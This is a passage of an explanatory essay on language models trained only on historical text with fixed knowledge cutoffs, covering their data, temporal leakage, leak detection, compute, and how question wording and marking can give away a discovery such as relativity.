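For recent cutoffs, the text is already digital and usually carries a date. Drinkall and colleagues used Wikipedia's edit history to rebuild every page as it stood on 31 December of each year. For cutoffs before the First World War, all the text comes from paper sources. Levine and colleagues, who developed Talkie, collected books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from no later than the end of 1930, a limit they chose because of American copyright law.

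The mix of training text matters for a physics test because physicists in 1913 worked mainly from journals. About 98% of the text behind TypewriterLM, the model with a 1913 cutoff, comes from books in Harvard's library, according to *A Language Model from 1913*. Those books include science, but papers from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, supply 70 million tokens, or 0.13%.

Libraries have photographed these pages, and optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the photographs into text, often with errors. In talkie's data, the word "everything" in a line from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* appears as "everytliinff".

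Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, describes the next steps in unusual detail for a set of small models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Kocur downloaded Polish items from the Internet Archive, a digital library, until the search returned nothing new, and added a smaller collection of literary works that people had already transcribed. Kocur then filtered the Archive's text. One filter, which removed about a tenth of the raw material, kept only documents in which at least 60% of the characters were letters, because ordinary prose is 75–80% letters while tables and failed scans are around 30%. Other filters removed documents in the wrong language, and a further pass removed duplicates. Kocur then searched for text from after 1918, since library dates are often wrong.

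Even after all this, much of the text is poor. Kocur corrected a sample by hand and found that only 0.68% of characters were wrong where the text was legible, but 45% of the sampled passages were beyond correction.

The filters may also be especially harmful to a model meant for physics. Kocur's cleaning program drops longer lines in which too few of the words are alphabetic. These were about a tenth of all lines but held 52% of all digits. TypewriterLM's developers similarly discard fragments with a high proportion of capitals or symbols. Such filters can remove equations or tables of Mercury's positions because they resemble failed scans. This hardly matters for a model meant to write period prose, but anyone building one to rediscover relativity would probably need to transcribe the mathematics separately.

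The developers then need a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. TypewriterLM's developers built theirs from the old text alone, because a modern tokenizer already has tokens for modern words. Pretraining works as it does for any other language model. Post-training is harder because the usual sample conversations come from modern people or models, which is one way later knowledge gets in.

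### The models so far

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | up to 1.2 | – | London English from 1800 on |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 2.9 | Victorian books in English |
| GPT-1900 | End of 1899 | 3.29 | 22 | English books and newspapers |
| GPT-1905 | End of 1904 | 3.29 | about 40 | English books and newspapers |
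| Ranke-4B | Several, 1913 to 1946 | 4 | 80 | Historical text up to each cutoff |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 140 (54 distinct) | English, nearly all books |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | up to 0.35 | 13 (6.7 distinct) | Polish, mostly periodicals |
| talkie-1930 | End of 1930 | 13 | 260 | Mainly English, many kinds |
| ChronoGPT | Every year, 1999 to 2024 | 1.55 | 21 for 1999, more for later years | English web pages, news and papers |
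| TiMaGPT | Every year, 2011 to 2022 | 0.12 | 2.5 each | English Wikipedia and news |
| DatedGPT | Every year, 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 | about 100 each | Educational web pages |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. Several of these projects are the work of one person or a small group. Simon Willison, who writes about software, tried Mr. Chatterbox and welcomed it as a model made entirely from 28,035 out-of-copyright books. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B.

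None of the cutoffs quite fits general relativity. The end of 1906 would be best. GPT-1905 comes closest, but it stops before special relativity, so it would have to rediscover both theories. Its model card, *GPT-1905*, places the cutoff just before Einstein's 1905 papers and describes Lorentz's electron theory as part of the model's knowledge. GPT-1900 suits special relativity better because it also stops before Lorentz's 1904 paper. However, the card for a stricter variant, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard version includes some later text. TypewriterLM and the earliest Ranke-4B stop at 1913, the year of Einstein and Grossmann's *Entwurf*. Talkie's data extends to fifteen years after general relativity was completed.

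Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger talkie, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, in the summer of 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, a project from autumn 2026, the historian Benjamin Breen alters single neurons in a talkie and asks the model who it is. He still used a version with 40 layers, which matches the 13-billion-parameter talkie.

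The models with yearly cutoffs come mostly from finance. Researchers there want to know whether a model can predict share prices from the news, and a model that has already read about the crash of 2008 will seem better at this than it is. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built ChronoGPT by training one model on 7 billion tokens from before 2000, in about three passes, then continuing year by year and saving a copy at each step. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists 26 of these copies. No copy has seen anything later than its own year, and this method takes much less computation than 26 separate runs. However, the later copies have also read more, and the model improved noticeably in 2013, when He and colleagues started adding good web pages. A difference between the 2010 and 2015 copies may therefore come from the amount or quality of their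 training text rather than from events between those years.

In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training twelve models separately on about 100 billion tokens each. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler, a program that copies the web, fetched them. A page fetched in 2014 may have been written much earlier, but the copy can't contain anything written later. Each model took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics cards, which a university can afford. One of the twelve has a 2014 cutoff, the date suggested above for residual connections. It is far too weak to run its own experiments on neural networks, but the same method would work for a larger model.

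### What the limits cost

An early cutoff doesn't seem to hurt a model's performance much by itself. Yan and colleagues' models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, had average scores between 39.4 and 41.8 on a set of standard tests. Drinkall and colleagues also reported steady scores from year to year, but this is weaker evidence because their models scored close to chance on several of the tests. On one test, all twelve models scored exactly 63.46%, which suggests that they were giving the same answer to every question.

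Transcription errors make historical models learn less from their text. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 documents, using the same amount of computing. Averaged over 63 tests, a model trained on conventional OCR output had only 30% of the "learning efficiency" of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning, which finds and repairs common patterns of error, raised this to just under 70%. Levine and colleagues don't define "learning efficiency", and they also describe it as a percentage of performance, so the result may not mean that 100 pages of cleaned OCR text are worth 70 pages transcribed by people. The gain from cleaning is large under either interpretation. Newer OCR systems based on language models make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts, so the team is building its own system for old documents.

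Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin on recent web pages, using talkie's design and the same amount of training compute. Talkie did worse on average, partly because standard tests include questions about things that didn't exist in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The team suspects that bad transcription and a different mix of subjects explain the remaining difference.

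The twin comparison is the best evidence on how much performance a model loses by training on old text, because it holds the design and the amount of computing fixed. The results are reassuring about language but much less so about technical work. In a related experiment, the team showed pairs of vintage and modern models a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse. Their only correct solutions were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model saw a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

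Size also matters. *A Language Model from 1913* compares several of these models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, where guessing scores about 25%. On the easier questions, talkie scored 55.8%, TypewriterLM 43.3%, GPT-1900 36.7% and TimeCapsuleLLM 30.3%. Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model from 2025, scored 77.4% with less than a third of talkie's parameters. On the harder questions, GPT-1900 and TimeCapsuleLLM did no better than guessing. Some of the questions require knowledge too recent for these models, but a model that can't answer school science questions is unlikely to discover relativity.

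GPT-1900's developer also compared models with different cutoffs using CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Later cutoffs gave higher scores: the model with the earliest cutoff scored 0.140, a later one scored 0.163, and one trained on text up to 1964 scored 0.190. A model trained on web text scored 0.260, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

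This rise across the three scores can't be attributed to the date alone, because the models also differ in the amount and kind of text they were trained on. GPT-1905 was trained on nearly twice as many tokens as GPT-1900. According to its model card, *GPT-1964*, the 1964 version was trained on books from only 1900 to 1922, and the rest of its text came from newspapers. The developer warns there that all the newspapers make the model mostly useless.

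### How much computing went in

A standard rule estimates the arithmetic needed to train a language model as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens read. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it.

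GPT-1900 needs some care here because its published figures don't seem to agree. The developer gives a ratio of 11 tokens per parameter, but *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the model card for one of its chat versions, lists 22 billion tokens and 3.29 billion parameters, which is a ratio of 6.7. The card also gives the network's dimensions, 34 layers with a width of 2,176. A layer of ordinary design has about 12 times the square of its width in parameters, so the layers hold

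$$34 \times 12 \times 2176^2 \approx 1.93 \text{ billion}.$$

The output stage adds another 0.07 billion, for a total of 2.0 billion, and 22 divided by 2.0 is 11. The other 1.29 billion parameters sit in tables where the model looks up a row for each token, which takes almost no arithmetic. Both figures are therefore right, and 2.0 billion is the one to use in the formula:

$$C_{\text{GPT-1900}} \approx 6 \times (2.0\times10^{9}) \times (22\times10^{9}) \approx 2.6\times10^{20}$$

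$$C_{\text{talkie}} \approx 6 \times (13\times10^{9}) \times (260\times10^{9}) \approx 2.0\times10^{22}$$

Talkie took nearly 80 times as much computing as GPT-1900.

AI companies rarely publish these numbers for their best models, but they can be roughly estimated from the cost of training. Evans put that cost at more than $200 million for a leading model. If a modern graphics card costs $2 an hour and does $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, $200 million buys 100 million hours, or about $1.4\times10^{26}$ operations. This is about 7,000 times talkie's total and over 500,000 times GPT-1900's. The estimate is probably too low for late 2026, since Evans expected the next generation of models to cost more.

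More money wouldn't close the gap, because there isn't enough old text. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, which they believe is enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. A common rule, which Drinkall and colleagues followed, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters. Training it would take $3\times10^{23}$ operations, about as many as GPT-3 needed. That is 15 times as many as talkie needed, but several hundred times fewer than the $200 million model. Evans says a leading model might need 50 trillion words of text.

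Developers can get more out of a small collection by training on it several times. TypewriterLM went through its text 2.6 times, but in Kocur's experiments a second pass through the data helped only about half as much as adding parameters. Evans suggests training a weak model on the old text and having it write paraphrases for a stronger model to train on. This avoids importing modern knowledge, and the stronger model might learn more from seeing the same fact worded in many ways, but the paraphrases can't add measurements that nobody had made.

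Hassabis spoke of giving a modern system a knowledge cutoff of 1901. On these numbers, nobody could train such a system from scratch with present methods, because there is far too little text from before 1901.

### What English leaves out

Most of these models are trained entirely or almost entirely on English text. Levine and colleagues chose English for talkie because checking the data requires close familiarity with the documents and they are native speakers. They call adding other languages a high priority.

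This gap is serious for physics. Planck's papers of 1900 and Einstein's of 1905, 1907, 1911 and 1915 all appeared in German. These papers contain the discoveries, so a test should leave out any published after the cutoff. But much of the earlier work they built on wasn't in English either. Ricci and Levi-Civita set out their calculus for curved spaces in French, in a German journal. An English reader in 1906 could find Riemann's lecture on curved space, which *Nature* had printed in translation in 1873, and Ernst Mach's criticism of Newton's absolute space, translated in 1893. But an English-only model with a 1906 cutoff would probably have the idea of curved space without the tools to calculate with it, and might have to invent them.

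Training only on English text is less of a problem for special relativity. James Clerk Maxwell wrote in English, and so did Albert Michelson and Edward Morley when they reported in 1887 that they couldn't detect the earth's motion through the aether.

Leaving out German text can also make a test stricter. A model trained only on English text up to 1911 might still have to discover the equivalence principle, because Einstein had published it in German. Testers would still need to search the corpus for the idea, since English journals printed summaries of foreign work.

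Models exist in other languages, though not yet in the ones that matter most for these targets. Besides Kocur's Polish models, *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a Classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff. Kocur's experience suggests that text in a smaller language can run out quickly. Kocur's search for Polish text was exhaustive, at least in the Internet Archive, but the final corpus has only 6.7 billion tokens, about a fortieth of talkie's training data. German and French should offer much more. Evans points out that a model trained on several traditions would combine texts that no scholar or library of the time had together, which would give it an advantage over the people whose discoveries it is meant to repeat.

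## How does later knowledge leak into the model?

A model trained on old text can pick up later knowledge because large collections of old text nearly always contain some newer material. This problem, called temporal leakage, has appeared in both of the largest vintage language models. An early version of talkie, whose training text was supposed to end with 1930, named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and listed three of his New Deal laws, though it misdated two of them. According to Levine and colleagues, the released version contains a little information about the Second World War and its aftermath, including the United Nations and the division of Germany.

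These leaks show that some of talkie's text probably dates from 1945 or later. Levine and colleagues suggested Turing's machine and the patents on the helicopter and xerography as targets for talkie. All of these were public by 1945, so a document that mentions the United Nations could also mention any of them.

### Wrong dates and later additions

The simplest leak is a modern document with an old date. TypewriterLM's developers relied on the date in Harvard's records, which for a book is the year of printing. For a journal or an annual report, it may be the year the series began, so later volumes got through. TypewriterLM gave 27 November 1918, five years after its cutoff, as the date Czechoslovakia became a republic. *A Language Model from 1913* traces this to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882, although the volume gives a different day.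 An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the journal of the House of Representatives began in 1789.

This mistake is especially serious for a physics test, because physicists published in long-running journals. The *Philosophical Magazine* began in 1798, so the same rule would date a 1920s volume full of papers on relativity to the eighteenth century.

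An old book can also contain newer writing. A small personal project, wal.sh's *presci-6L256d*, uses a cutoff of 1543, the year Copernicus published his sun-centred system. Roughly a quarter of a sample of its raw texts contained later vocabulary, almost all of it from nineteenth-century translators' prefaces and editorial notes. GPT-1900's text of a work by the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who died in 1906, came with a translator's foreword that named Einstein. Cutting the foreword wouldn't fully solve this, because a translator who knew about Einstein presumably also chose the English words for the rest of the book.

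After training had finished, Kocur found the same problem in the Polish corpus. One of the two sources was a library that files works by literary period, regardless of when they were translated. Ninety of its documents were later text, including eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Thirteen documents from the other source, the Internet Archive, were scans from a lending collection of modern editions, and none could be detected from the date field.

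### Transcription and tokenizers

Transcription can add later knowledge to an old page. The newer OCR systems insert modern facts because they contain a language model, which fills in damaged passages with likely wording. Levine and colleagues give no examples and don't say how often this happens. The risk is presumably highest where the page is hardest to read. Checking the publication date wouldn't catch these errors, because the date is correct. Someone would have to compare the transcription with the photograph of the page.

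Gebhart and Funk (2026) point out in *SciTBERT* that later knowledge can also leak in through the tokenizer. A model with a modern tokenizer might start with a single token for "spacetime". Gebhart and Funk built a separate tokenizer for each of their thirteen yearly models of papers and patents. This leak is probably minor for a rediscovery test, since a token shows only that a string of letters is common, not what it means.

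### Post-training

Post-training can bring in later knowledge even when the pretraining text contains none. The easiest way to teach a model to answer questions is to train it on a modern model's answers. GPT-1900's developer did this, according to *A Language Model from 1913*. A modern model writing in a Victorian style can easily avoid mentioning aeroplanes, but it may still explain heat or light the way a modern textbook does.

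Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made conversations. They began talkie's post-training with questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference books. In the next stage, they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Talkie answered a set of artificial prompts, and training made the kind of answer that Claude scored higher more likely. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie and trained talkie on a selection of them.

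A judge can only choose among answers that talkie has already written, so it is a poor way to pass on facts, but it can pass on preferences. Levine and colleagues concede that this kind of training "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically", and after it the early version wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website. They hope to use vintage models as judges in future.

This hardly matters for etiquette, but it would matter much more in post-training on physics, because a judge that knows relativity may give a higher score to an answer that doubts the aether. After enough rounds, the model would doubt the aether even if it had never read about Einstein.

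TypewriterLM's developers used the most careful of the three recipes. Every answer in its training examples had to come from a passage written before the cutoff and use only words from that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". A program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Claude wrote the first thousand questions to fit these answers, and people checked them. The developers then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for another 287,860 answers. Modern models still helped to select the examples, so they could have introduced modern preferences. When a modern judge compared the better TypewriterLM version with GPT-1900 on 376 prompts, it preferred TypewriterLM 46.5% of the time, so the strict rule doesn't seem to have made the answers much worse.

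### What went into GPT-1900

GPT-1900 matters more than its size suggests because its developer trained it specifically to reason about physics. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says the standard base model was trained on "some post-1900 data" but doesn't give the amount or subject.

The main physics models come from that standard version. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model card by the developer mhla, describes a model built on the standard 22-billion-token base and trained with rewards to reason about experiments that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. Another card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, shows that this line of models had an extra round of pretraining on physics texts from before 1905. Those texts could include Planck's formula, Lorentz's 1904 transformations and even Poincaré's Saint Louis lecture.

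Good answers from these models are therefore weaker evidence of rediscovery than you would expect from the name GPT-1900. The extra physics is acceptable if testers describe the cutoff as 1904 instead of 1899. The unexplained later text is a bigger problem, because it might be anything from a few 1901 newspapers to a chapter on relativity. Failures are still informative, since leaked text could only have helped the models.

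The developer also trained a stricter series, limiting both the base model's training data and the physics texts to material from before 1900. If the strict models do as well as the standard ones on the same problems, the leak probably didn't matter. If they do worse, the reason could be the leak or the loss of legitimate physics from 1900 to 1904, and telling which would require a third model with a clean 1904 cutoff.

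### Detecting leaks

Developers usually start by searching for words that didn't exist in the period. Talkie's developers scored whole documents by their n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words or characters. Information about Roosevelt and the United Nations still got through.

Kocur's account shows how fiddly this is. The search excluded 3,733 of 298,102 documents, 418 of them only because they were duplicates. The word "hitler" appeared in 331 documents before the cleaning and in none afterwards. But "stalin" had to come off the list of forbidden words because it was a surname in the Polish press in 1914. Dates caused false alarms too. An encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the OCR had misread 1289, and a loan from 1908 really was due to be paid off in 1968. The line filter that discarded so many digits had also removed nearly half of the numbers that looked like years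 from 1919 to 2029, which left less evidence of leaks for the search to find.

A second method is to ask the model about later events. TypewriterLM's developers asked five vintage models 1,744 questions. Each question described an event and asked what the model knew about it, and an LLM judge checked the answer for correct details that weren't in the question. The table shows these results and each model's bits per byte on descriptions of events before and after its cutoff. If a model has a version trained to answer questions, the table uses that version.

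| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, before | Bits per byte, after | Ratio | Earlier events known | Later events known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 1.320 | 1.870 | 1.42 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.227 | 1.616 | 1.32 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.541 | 2.186 | 1.42 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
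| Llama 3.1 (modern) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 | – | – |

A model can score low in the last column because it recalls few events from any period, even if later text leaked into its training data. TypewriterLM recalled something about only a fifth of the events from its own period, which presumably appeared many times in its training text. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its score of 0.6% means that about 3% of later events were in that text. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall, or lower, because some correct details may be lucky guesses. Mr. Chatterbox and TimeCapsuleLLM recall so little about anything that their low scores are almost no evidence about leaks.

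Guessing can also make a model appear to have leaked knowledge when it has none. *Reading or Remembering?* gave language models only a date and asked whether American economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. The score was the chance that a model would rank a random "yes" quarter above a random "no" quarter, so blind guessing gives 0.5. A model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it couldn't have known about, so treating any score above 0.5 as evidence of a leak would have been a mistake. The researchers recommend putting the same questions to a model that can't know the answers and comparing the scores. For relativity, TimeCapsuleLLM could in principle serve as this control, but it is too weak to be much use.

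### What the ratio can reveal

The ratio in the table is a model's bits per byte on events after its cutoff divided by its bits per byte on events before it. A model trained on plenty of text from both periods should score about 1. Llama 3.1, which was trained on text about the whole twentieth century, shows no rise in bits per byte around 1913 or 1930. The ratios of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 are therefore good evidence that the vintage models weren't trained on large amounts of later text.

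They are almost useless for finding a small leak. If TypewriterLM had perfectly memorised the description of one of the 1,168 later events, its score on that event would be zero. Counting each event equally, the average would fall only from 1.616 to about 1.615, and the ratio from 1.317 to 1.316. The standard GPT-1900 base model has a higher ratio, 1.40, even though it contains later text.

Ranking models by the ratio would also be misleading. Talkie has one of the highest ratios despite containing information about the United Nations. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest, probably because it predicts everything badly, so its predictions have less room to get worse. Llama's ratio of 1.42 is based on only 38 events after its own cutoff.

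Kocur's version of the test is more sensitive because it scores individual terms. Terms from after 1918 were about 3.1 bits per byte harder for the largest Polish model to predict than terms from the period, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap. However, the test mostly detects unfamiliar words. "NKWD", the Polish name for Stalin's secret police, scored 8.17 bits per byte, but the Polish for "Second World War" scored only 0.73, less than the average for period terms, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. The central claim of special relativity, that light has the same speed for every observer, is also made of ordinary words, so a model might predict it easily whether or not its training data included it.

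Other methods use a model's predictions to judge whether a particular document was in its training text. The scores tested in *Reading or Remembering?* mostly sorted documents by era and type rather than by whether the model had trained on them. The researchers could check this because the training text of one model, OLMo-2, is searchable. An exact search showed that the central-bank documents in that text stopped in November 2022, a year before the official cutoff. Searching the training text is much more reliable than inferring its contents from the model's output, but it requires developers to publish the text, as Kocur did.

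### Dropping every document that names Einstein

For a test of relativity, one could filter out every document that contains the word "Einstein", but how well this works depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff at the end of 1899, the filter removes hardly any legitimate physics, because Einstein published his first paper in 1901. With a 1906 cutoff, the best date for testing general relativity, it would remove special relativity, which should be in the training data. With a 1911 or 1914 cutoff, it would remove much of the physics that the test is meant to start from.

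Even with the 1899 cutoff, filtering loses some valid old text, because filters usually drop whole documents and a document may be a whole book. Modern publishers mainly reissue the old physics that turned out to matter, and a new foreword is likely to mention Einstein. The filter would then remove Boltzmann's work and keep that of his forgotten contemporaries. A hundred reissued books of 150,000 tokens each would total 15 million tokens. That is only 0.03% of TypewriterLM's corpus, so losing them would barely affect standard test results, but it equals about a fifth of the corpus's Royal Society papers by token count.

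Filters on other words have a similar problem. GPT-1900's developer rejects documents that contain several words from a list including "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation". Victorian writers used "quantum" for an amount, "nuclear" for the centre of a cell and "radiation" for heat, so the filter could reject a good encyclopedia from 1890. "Relativity" is also an unreliable sign of later text, since nineteenth-century philosophers wrote at length about the relativity of knowledge.

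Cutting the pages that contain later material would usually be better than dropping the whole book, and finding a scan of the original printing would be better still. Both take human labour, but that seems manageable for the few hundred works that matter most to a physics test.

### One document in a million

Suppose only one document in a million that passed a filter was from after the cutoff. Kocur's documents, mostly issues of periodicals, average about 23,000 tokens. At that length, talkie's 260 billion tokens would make about 11 million documents, 11 of them leaks. If the documents were newspaper articles of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents and 260 leaks. Either way, the leaked text would total about 260,000 tokens, several times the length of Einstein's popular book on relativity.

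Most leaked documents would have nothing to do with relativity. If one in a hundred explained it, the chance that at least one explanation got in would be

$$1 - 0.99^{11} \approx 10\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - 0.99^{260} \approx 93\%,$$

depending on the length of the documents. One in a million is also very optimistic. The 90 later documents that Kocur found after a careful cleaning are about 300 per million, although they were mostly literary translations.

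A model that reads one explanation among millions of documents probably won't be able to recite it. *Reading or Remembering?* cites earlier work showing that memorisation increases with model size and the number of copies of a text, so today's small vintage models are less at risk than larger ones would be. But a leak can affect a discovery test even if the model can't recite the text, because testers can ask the same question many times. If a leak raised the chance of proposing a constant speed of light from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the chance of seeing the idea at least once in a thousand attempts would rise from 1% to 63%. Training with rewards could then make that rare answer common.

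Testers only need to keep out one idea, which gives them an advantage over developers who want a model free of all later history. Before training starts, testers could search the whole corpus for the many ways of expressing that idea, including those that use no modern words, and check every match by hand.

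## How do the question and the marking give the answer away?

Even if a model's training data contains nothing from after the cutoff date, its examiners can give away the answer because they know which discovery they are looking for. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against a "guiding hand", yet they would ask a system with only pre-1905 knowledge to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks.

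A physicist in 1904 had no slow clocks to explain, because nobody had yet seen a moving clock run slow. Joseph Larmor had predicted something close to this effect in 1897, calculating that electrons circling inside a moving atom would take longer over each orbit. Einstein extended the effect to every clock in 1905. The first direct measurement came in 1938, when Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell examined the light from fast-moving hydrogen atoms. The request would therefore give the system one of the theory's predictions to work back from.

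Working back is easy if the request includes the formula. Take the light clock again, with its mirrors a distance $L$ apart, and suppose the system learns that a tick lasting $t_0 = 2L/c$ at rest lasts $t = t_0/\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$ when the clock moves at speed $v$. This rearranges to $c^2t_0^2 = c^2t^2 - v^2t^2$, so the distance the light covers during one tick is

$$d = 2\sqrt{L^2 + \left(\frac{vt}{2}\right)^2} = \sqrt{c^2t_0^2 + v^2t^2} = ct.$$

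Telling the model that light in the moving clock still travels at $c$ gives away the part of the theory that was hard to think of. A vaguer request would give away less. Even the formula leaves something to find, since Ives never accepted relativity and took his measurement as support for the aether theory of Larmor and Lorentz.

Benrimoh and colleagues also suggest asking about the behaviour of light and electromagnetic waves. That question is much fairer, because physicists in 1904 were already struggling with it.

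### What examiners can give away

Examiners who know the answer can let hindsight into the question by choosing the anomaly that matters, selecting the relevant observations, or naming the assumption to doubt. They can also help the model at the end by stopping the test or awarding the mark as soon as the right words appear.

Mercury's orbit is an example of a well-chosen anomaly. In 1906, astronomers couldn't fully explain the motion of either Mercury or the moon. The moon's deviations turned out to come mostly from unevenness in the earth's rotation, while explaining Mercury's required a new theory of gravity. An examiner who asks only about Mercury has already picked out the anomaly that needed a new theory. GPT-1900's developer made a similar selection by training the model on experiments that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain.

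Asking a question can reveal its answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, discuss this problem in tests where models "forecast" events that have already happened. They imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can mark the answer only if alien life has already been found, so the answer must be yes. They also found that weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one set written from news reports. One of those questions asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would think to ask unless it had been. Similarly, asking a model limited to physics from before relativity "Why do moving clocks run slow?" reveals that they do.

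Selecting the observations can be most of the work of making a discovery. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes an experiment in which 14 people received the planets' distances from the sun and their orbital periods, without knowing what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's third law, which makes the square of a planet's period proportional to the cube of its distance, and one more nearly did. Kepler found it in 1618, more than twenty years after he started looking for a relation between the two. But he had to decide which quantities to compare, while the people in the experiment were given only one pair. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs to try.

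Early discovery programs had the same advantage. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a 1979 program that found versions of Kepler's third law and the ideal gas law. The program could ignore irrelevant variables, but its users chose which variables to include.

In a more recent case, Google's co-scientist, a group of language models that propose and rank hypotheses, reached the same explanation of how certain viruses use the tails of other viruses as an unpublished study had. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system had only the researchers' question, introduction and list of references. These gave it a lot of help, because a good reference list for a finished study leaves out nearly everything that turned out not to matter. Tiago Dias da Costa, one of the researchers, hoped that AI could "direct us to the most important questions", as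 quoted in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, but in this test the researchers supplied the question.

In a conversation, an examiner who replies "go on" to a remark about time but "anything else?" to a remark about the aether is steering the model. Even if every prompt is neutral, a generous marker might accept "perhaps time is not absolute" as relativity, although Leibniz and Mach had both denied absolute time well before 1905.

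*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) measured how often an LLM judge gives credit when it shouldn't. The judge was given research questions written from astronomy papers up to a cutoff, and decided whether later papers had taken them up. It credited 74% of a sample of 90 questions. When Mao swapped in papers retrieved for a different question, the judge should have credited none, but it still credited 20%.

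### How much a hint is worth

Suppose a prompt lists three assumptions of the physics of 1904 and adds that one of them is false. A model that picks at random will be right one time in three. If it gets five independent guesses and the examiners count any success, the chance of passing is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%.$$

We can measure a hint's help in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A hint that narrows $N$ equally likely possibilities to $k$ gives $\log_2(N/k)$ bits. More generally, a hint that raises the chance of the right answer from $p$ to $q$ gives $\log_2(q/p)$ bits.

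Nobody knows how many assumptions a physicist of 1904 could have doubted. If there were a thousand, finding the false one would take about 10 bits of information. The list of three supplies 8.4 of them and leaves 1.6 for the model to find. When success is unlikely, allowing five guesses multiplies the chance of at least one success by nearly five, which is worth about 2.3 bits. In this example, the examiners have supplied more or less all the information needed through the list and the extra guesses. Without the list, five random guesses would succeed only 0.5% of the time.

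This arithmetic covers only the choice among ideas that somebody has already listed. It leaves out the work of thinking of the idea and building a theory on it.

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested how models perform when information is removed from the question. It gave them 97 physics problems, each with a hidden equation to find by running up to 100 simulated experiments. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 66% of the equations with a full description of the set-up. It found 49% without the description, 36% when the meanings of the variables were also removed, and 31% when the variables' names were also replaced by labels such as "var_1". OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 63% to 28%. Both models are old, so these scores are out of date, but the full information roughly doubled each model's success rate without ever stating the equation.

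An easier question asked first can act as a hint, even if it doesn't mention the problem being tested. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. He had recently worked them out, and the model had no access to his results. After five minutes, it wrongly answered that there were none. In a new session, Lupsasca first asked about the same equation in flat space, with no black hole. The model solved that, and when he repeated the original question, it found the right answer in 18 minutes.

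Lupsasca knew that the two equations had the same symmetry structure, so he knew the easier one would be a good warm-up. This is a fairly mild case of hindsight, since many physicists would have tried flat space first anyway. With one failure and one success, luck may also have played a part.

### The water-wave experiment

The best evidence on hints comes from a controlled comparison. Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026), in *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, asked AI agents for a formula giving the strength of the interaction among $n$ waves on deep water. Researchers working with Claude had found the formula in March 2026, but it became public only on 26 June. The agents ran on 20–22 June without internet access, so they couldn't look up the formula.

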